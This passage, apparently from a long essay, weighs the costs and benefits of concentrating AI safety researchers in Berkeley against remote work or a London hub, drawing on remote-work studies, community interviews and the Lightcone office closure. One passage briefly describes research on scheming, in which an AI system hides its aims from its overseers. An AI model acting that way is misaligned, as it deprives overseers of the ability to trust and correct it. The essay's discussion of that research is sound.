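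Distance may also no longer be a disadvantage. Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Disrupting Science*, examined more than ten million research teams and found that remote collaboration had reduced breakthroughs on average since 1961. The negative effect faded from the 2010s and then turned positive. *Disrupting science*, a VoxEU column about the work, suggests that better remote-work technology is the likely reason. Frey worked on both studies, so their disagreement probably doesn't reflect opposing camps on remote work. Recent papers have also had less time to collect citations, which makes the last few years harder to judge.

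Experiments avoid the problem that different kinds of people choose to work remotely. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Andrews 2022) describes two by Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav. In the first, teams thought of new uses for frisbees and bubble wrap, and those in the same room produced 15% to 20% more ideas than those on video. In the second, 1,490 engineers at a multinational company suggested ideas that could become real products. Teams that met in person produced about 15% more ideas, and their ideas were more original. Teams on video were at least as good at choosing which idea to pursue.

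At that rate, a team that would have 23 ideas in a room has about 20 on a call. These were single meetings, though, so they don't show that people need to live near one another all year. A remote organisation could bring everyone together for a few days to plan new research, then let them carry it out from home.

The newest study found advantages to remote work. Song, Liu and Agarwal (2026), in *Remote Work*, used job adverts to work out when iPhone app makers had started to allow remote work, then compared their apps with others between May 2020 and June 2023. Apps whose makers adopted remote work got more major releases and more new features, and the share of features that were original did not fall. Teams also grew and gained a wider range of skills, probably because they could hire from more places. The gains were larger for teams with experience of open-source projects, where people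 in different places work on separate parts of a program.

Job adverts are an imperfect guide to when a firm changed its policy, because firms advertise most when they are growing, and growing firms may release more features anyway. Song and colleagues checked their result with several other methods. They also cite Gibbs and colleagues, who found that IT professionals' output per hour fell by 8% to 19% when they worked fully remotely. A company can therefore release more by hiring more people, even if each of them gets less done.

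### From patents and apps to AI safety

Apart from Moretti's, these studies are about whether members of a team should work in the same place, not whether the whole field should be in one city. A team with desks at LISA in London counts as local in Lin and colleagues' data, just like one in Berkeley. Their results are a reason for a London organisation to have an office, but not to move to California.

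The studies also apply better to some kinds of AI safety work than to others. An engineer building software to test a model does much the same job as an app developer, and can probably do it well from another city. In Axios' *Remote collaborators don't generate as many breakthrough scientific ideas* (2023), the sociologist Erin Leahey suggested that data analysis may suit remote teams because people can divide it into small, separate tasks. Developing a new theory of how AI systems pursue goals is harder to divide, so researchers doing that may gain more from being together.

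Publishing reduces the advantage of living nearby. *Innovation, Spillovers and Economic Geography* (2025) cites studies of European regions which suggest that routine innovations, based on knowledge that people haven't written down, mostly help others in the same region, while cutting-edge innovations produce knowledge that travels widely. A researcher in Melbourne can read a new safety paper the day it appears, but not research that is kept private. By late 2020 Vaniver had left MIRI and was doing private research. He said the concentration of people in the Bay Area made this possible.

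Output is also much harder to measure in AI safety than in the fields these studies cover. A count of papers would include almost none of MIRI's private research, however good it was. It would also leave out a conversation that persuaded a company to delay a dangerous model, which might matter more than a year of papers. Studies of patents will understate the value of gathering if it mainly helps with conversations like that, and overstate it if people in a hub mostly produce more papers on ideas their friends already like.

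The AI safety organisations' own experience is weak evidence at best. MIRI's researchers thought they worked better in small groups during the pandemic, but they had no comparison group and were judging their own work. Employers that reject most remote applicants have fewer people to choose from, so they presumably think working in person is worth that. But employers in the same city disagree, since FAR.AI was willing to hire research scientists remotely.

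Training programmes could test this at little cost. A programme with more good applicants than desks could assign the desks by lottery, give the other applicants the same mentors by video, and ask outside researchers to judge both groups' work without knowing who had been in the office. If the programme had offices in both London and Berkeley, it could also randomly assign willing participants to one or the other, which would help separate the value of having colleagues in the room from the value of being in Berkeley.

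## What does reliance on one place cost AI safety work?

Gathering in one place can make AI safety work worse as well as better. People who live and work together may make the same mistakes, and capable people who cannot move to the Bay Area may never join. Oliver Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace raised some of the most serious doubts. They ran a large shared office in Berkeley and closed it in 2023 because they were no longer sure that the work it supported did good.

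### Sharing the same mistakes

Researchers have to guess how soon dangerous AI will arrive and what might prevent harm. They can't test most of these guesses for years, so they look to the views of colleagues they respect, who may have formed those views the same way.

Transformer's late-2025 article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* warns of groupthink in London and the Bay Area, where researchers and funders work in a handful of buildings and often live with or date one another. One of its examples is mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's inner workings produce its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them. University researchers complained that newcomers kept reinventing existing methods. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving,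 belongs to the circle the article criticises. But a research fashion can also spread among people who don't live together, because students need supervisors and funders need people to fund.

The article also quotes researchers with similar worries about studies of scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims from the people overseeing it. They pointed out that a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of these papers and belonged to a close community that already expected very powerful AI soon. They compared this with the 1970s, when researchers hoping to find language in apes read too much into the animals' signs.

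Nobody seems to have published a survey comparing the beliefs of AI safety workers in the Bay Area with those of AI safety workers elsewhere. A 2023 survey covered 2,778 published AI researchers, and a 2026 survey covered 59 leaders and thinkers on existential risk and AI safety, but any difference between the two groups' beliefs could come from their professions rather than where they live. The closest comparison by place covers the general public. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Carnegie California AI Survey* (2025), more than half of employed Bay Area residents said AI had changed their career path or focus, or was making them think about their job prospects. The area stood out from the rest of the state, but it also has far more technology jobs.

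Interviews from February 2023 suggest how people in Berkeley might come to share beliefs. *The Seeker's Game* retells the experiences of about ten people, most of them involved in AI alignment. One young researcher avoided asking questions that might sound stupid because he feared that possible mentors would dismiss him. Another found it hard to ask whether effective altruism was doing harm, because most of his friends and colleagues belonged to it and he expected to lose them if he left. By the time the interviews appeared, the first man agreed less with his account, but the second still agreed with his. The interviewer picked some stories because they were surprising and did not know how typical they were.

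The best reply, made in *aog's Shortform*, is that members of a close intellectual scene feel less pressure to defer to people who don't share their assumptions, so they are freer to develop ideas that outsiders would find odd. Until recently, for example, most academics considered AI safety a fringe subject, and a community that deferred to them would have dropped it. This is a better argument for starting a field in a close group than for keeping it there once thousands of people have joined.

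### When a single hub goes wrong

The participant in the 2020 debate who valued being near the people shaping the future also listed three dangers of having one hub. A harmful idea or bad norm could take hold there, members could absorb the biases of the society around them, and an outsider could attack the hub. The participant also found the intellectual climate in the United States increasingly scary and thought Bay Area rationalists sometimes overcompensated for it.

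Bad norms in one city don't have to spread to others. A member of the Vienna group wrote that it had none of the Bay Area craziness they had read about. This is one person's impression, but it fits the idea that groups tend to keep their early character because people join when they feel comfortable with the existing members.

The field's worst shock so far was the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange based in the Bahamas, amid fraud in November 2022. Its charitable fund, which had supported many AI safety projects, collapsed with it. Lightcone, which ran the Berkeley office, had received a good part of its 2022 income from that fund, according to *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run*. In mid-2023 Lightcone still did not know whether it would have to return the money. FTX had also funded groups in other cities, so spreading researchers out would not have protected them, though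 having more independent donors would have.

### Recruits who never hear about the work

Vaniver wanted the organisations in one place but healthy groups near every major university, with research written up openly so that newcomers anywhere could catch up. However, the organisations hire the people who run the groups, which undermines this plan.

He thought student groups could cope with this better than others because they have to expect members to leave after graduating. A Yale graduate leaving New Haven is less of a surprise than a professional leaving Austin for the Bay Area. Student groups can still collapse when a gifted organiser graduates, but he believed that at least one had survived several changes of leadership. Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey supports his view that such groups matter for recruitment.

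Many possible recruits have had no in-person contact with the community. *Most smart and skilled people are outside of the EA* cites a 2024 survey of Astral Codex Ten readers in which 1,392 of 5,981 respondents had been to a meetup. About 4,600 had not, more than ten times mingyuan's estimate of the size of the Bay Area community. If one in 50 of them would make a good AI safety researcher, that is about 90 people. The person who started *One hub or many* worried that fewer people would get involved if good in-person conversation required moving to the Bay Area, when a decent meetup in the nearest city might have been enough.

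However, the field doesn't seem short of applicants. Applications to MATS, the training programme, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and by late 2025 it was almost as hard to get into as Harvard, according to Transformer. Beginners probably face a shortage of places and mentors. Reliance on the Bay Area may do more to keep out experienced engineers, professors and civil servants, who are unlikely to apply to a training programme and have more to give up by moving.

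### People who cannot move

Rents and visa rules keep out some people who want to come. In September 2025 the US government announced a $100,000 fee for many new applications for its main skilled-work visa, a large sum for a small non-profit.

Berkeley is particularly difficult for parents. Damian Tatum, a reader in New Orleans, suspected that some members said they didn't want children because they lived where raising them was impractical. He owned a three-bedroom house with a separate unit to rent out, and his total housing costs were under $1,000 a month. Another reader agreed and predicted a "rationalist baby boom" within five years if the community moved somewhere cheaper. Neither had any data, but if they are right, Berkeley will tend to lose people in mid-career, when they have the most experience to pass on.

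People outside the hub can also miss out on work because employers don't know them. Alex Altair, who had been vetting applicants for his research team, Dovetail, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew. Choosing acquaintances saves time, which matters to people who expect dangerous AI within a few years, but it favours applicants who meet employers at parties.

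A cheaper hub would exclude other people. In 2020 several members objected to moving to rural America because gay and transgender members could live openly in the Bay Area and might face hostility in a conservative town. The Bay Area's tolerance probably brings in some able people who would not feel safe in many cheaper places.

### Doing more good at home

Tatum advised rationalists to move back home. He thought a person who applied scientific reasoning to local problems could achieve more where few others did. Someone with family in rural Oklahoma might get to talk to mayors and school boards, and a campaign to change the voting system in Charleston, West Virginia, might do more good than a job at a Bay Area start-up. He was not a regular member of the community and asked readers to treat his suggestions with extreme scepticism.

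One reader replied that this assumed people would listen to "the lonely rational person", who might well burn out without like-minded company. Tatum had remarked that few people would care about Catholicism if all Catholics lived in Rome. The reader answered that the religion would disappear in one generation if each Catholic lived in a different town.

Tatum was writing about rationality in general, and his argument doesn't work well for technical research, because a new way of testing an AI system is no more useful in West Virginia than in Berkeley. It works better for politics. He pointed out that a party whose voters all lived in two coastal states would keep losing the Senate, and California has only two of the 100 senators no matter how many AI safety researchers live there.

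In 2026, after an attack on Sam Altman, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that a technical community focused on extinction had raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anger into political action. Organisers in Ohio or Oklahoma could help build that coalition, but they would need political skills that a researcher who moves home may not have.

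### Why the Lightcone offices closed

Lightcone opened its office in August 2021 for people working on existential risk and related projects. Between 500 and 600 people used it, and three organisations, including FAR.AI, had their main office there. Rent, food and contractors cost $110,000 a month, and Lightcone's own staff time added about $75,000 a year:

12 × $110,000 + $75,000 = $1,395,000 a year

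In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), Habryka and Pace published the reasons for the closure that they had given the office's users. Habryka had thought the office was valuable only if the people it served were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. Even before FTX collapsed, he had begun to doubt that they were, and the collapse increased his doubt.

He suspected that people worried about AI had sped up its development. He thought they had played a large part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He also guessed that training language models on human judgements, a method that came partly from safety research, had made the models easier to sell and so attracted investment. He wasn't confident about any of this, but he thought harm was likely enough that he could no longer justify the effort.

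Some of Habryka's doubts were about Berkeley itself. Many alignment researchers had told him that they found it hard to think clearly there, and several people he had considered promising now wanted to keep away. When a commenter on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* asked why, the answer was that people had to show "good judgement" by holding certain views, in a status hierarchy with high stakes and unclear rules. The pressure had grown after FTX's collapse made money scarcer. Habryka didn't know whether people who left did better work. He also wondered whether he was finding fancy reasons to dislike a community that had become more professional and less like the one he had enjoyed.

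Pace had seen few new projects come out of the office, except among people who already had a long history together. This is evidence against the hope that sharing a building will lead people to start working together, though it is one organiser's impression of a year and a half. He also regretted that the main reason for admitting people had been their good standing with funders and established organisations. Habryka had given in to pressure to keep out interesting people who were socially awkward, and thought this was probably a terrible mistake.

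Friendships with people at the AI companies can make criticism harder. One person in *The Seeker's Game* thought a friend's work at an AI company might be anything from insignificant to disastrous for civilisation. He said nothing because he was unsure and the conversation would have been unbearably awkward. Habryka reported that influential people had asked him to delete or discourage LessWrong posts on several subjects, including whether OpenAI took alignment seriously. He did not say whether these people worked for the AI companies.

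Readers disagreed about how bad things were. One reported learning about alignment more than three times as fast after coming to the office as a MATS participant. Habryka believed a "really substantial fraction" of researchers were mainly trying to make alignment look respectable, but another reader guessed that only 10% to 20% of the field was. One person thought the community had brought advanced AI forward by about five years, while another gave a 3% chance that it had done so by more than ten. A field-builder in France was surprised to learn that the office had led people to join the AI companies, because people there wanted to slow the companies down or work on alignment.

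The closure changed less than these arguments might suggest. According to one commenter, the organisations in the office raised money for a new office within weeks, from the same donors who funded Lightcone. This was probably FAR.Labs, which opened in Berkeley that month. Lightcone later opened Lighthaven, where it charges for most things and gives permanent space to only 10 to 20 people, compared with more than 100 at the old office. Most of the Lightcone staff's doubts were about which people and projects they were helping, and moving a harmful project to another city would not make it any better. The staff had not concluded that meeting in person was unimportant.

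### What a second large centre would change

London is already a second centre, and it mainly helps people who can't move to Berkeley. Someone who can't get an American visa may be able to work in Britain, and a European with elderly parents can live closer to them. With two centres, a change in one country's politics or a large earthquake on the fault that runs through Berkeley also would not stop most of the field's work at once.

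The effect on shared mistakes depends on whether people in the two cities think independently. Suppose 100 researchers each estimate when dangerous AI will arrive, and the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.2, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. Averaging the estimates is then only as reliable as averaging this many independent ones:

100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.2) ≈ 4.8

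The table shows what happens if half of them work in another city. The correlations are invented.

| Where the 100 people work | Correlation between people in different cities | Equivalent number of independent estimates |
|---|---|---|
| One city | | 4.8 |
| Two cities, 50 in each | 0.15 | 5.5 |
| Two cities, 50 in each | 0 | 9.3 |

A second city nearly doubles the number of independent views if its researchers make up their own minds, but hardly helps if they read the same websites and apply to the same donors. The scenes aog describes can span several cities, and one example links MIRI in Berkeley with Conjecture in London. Choosing a city for its like-minded people could make the problem worse, but *Where would we set up the next EA hubs* calls being around such people "the entire point of having a hub".

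Working for a different kind of employer probably helps more than working in a different city. Most of the researchers who criticised the scheming studies worked at the British government's AI Security Institute, which does not depend on the donors who fund most of the non-profits.

A second centre in London does little to distance AI safety work from the AI companies, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have offices there. Non-profits in both cities also depend on the same few donors. And someone who could persuade a school board in Oklahoma would still have to leave home to work in either city.
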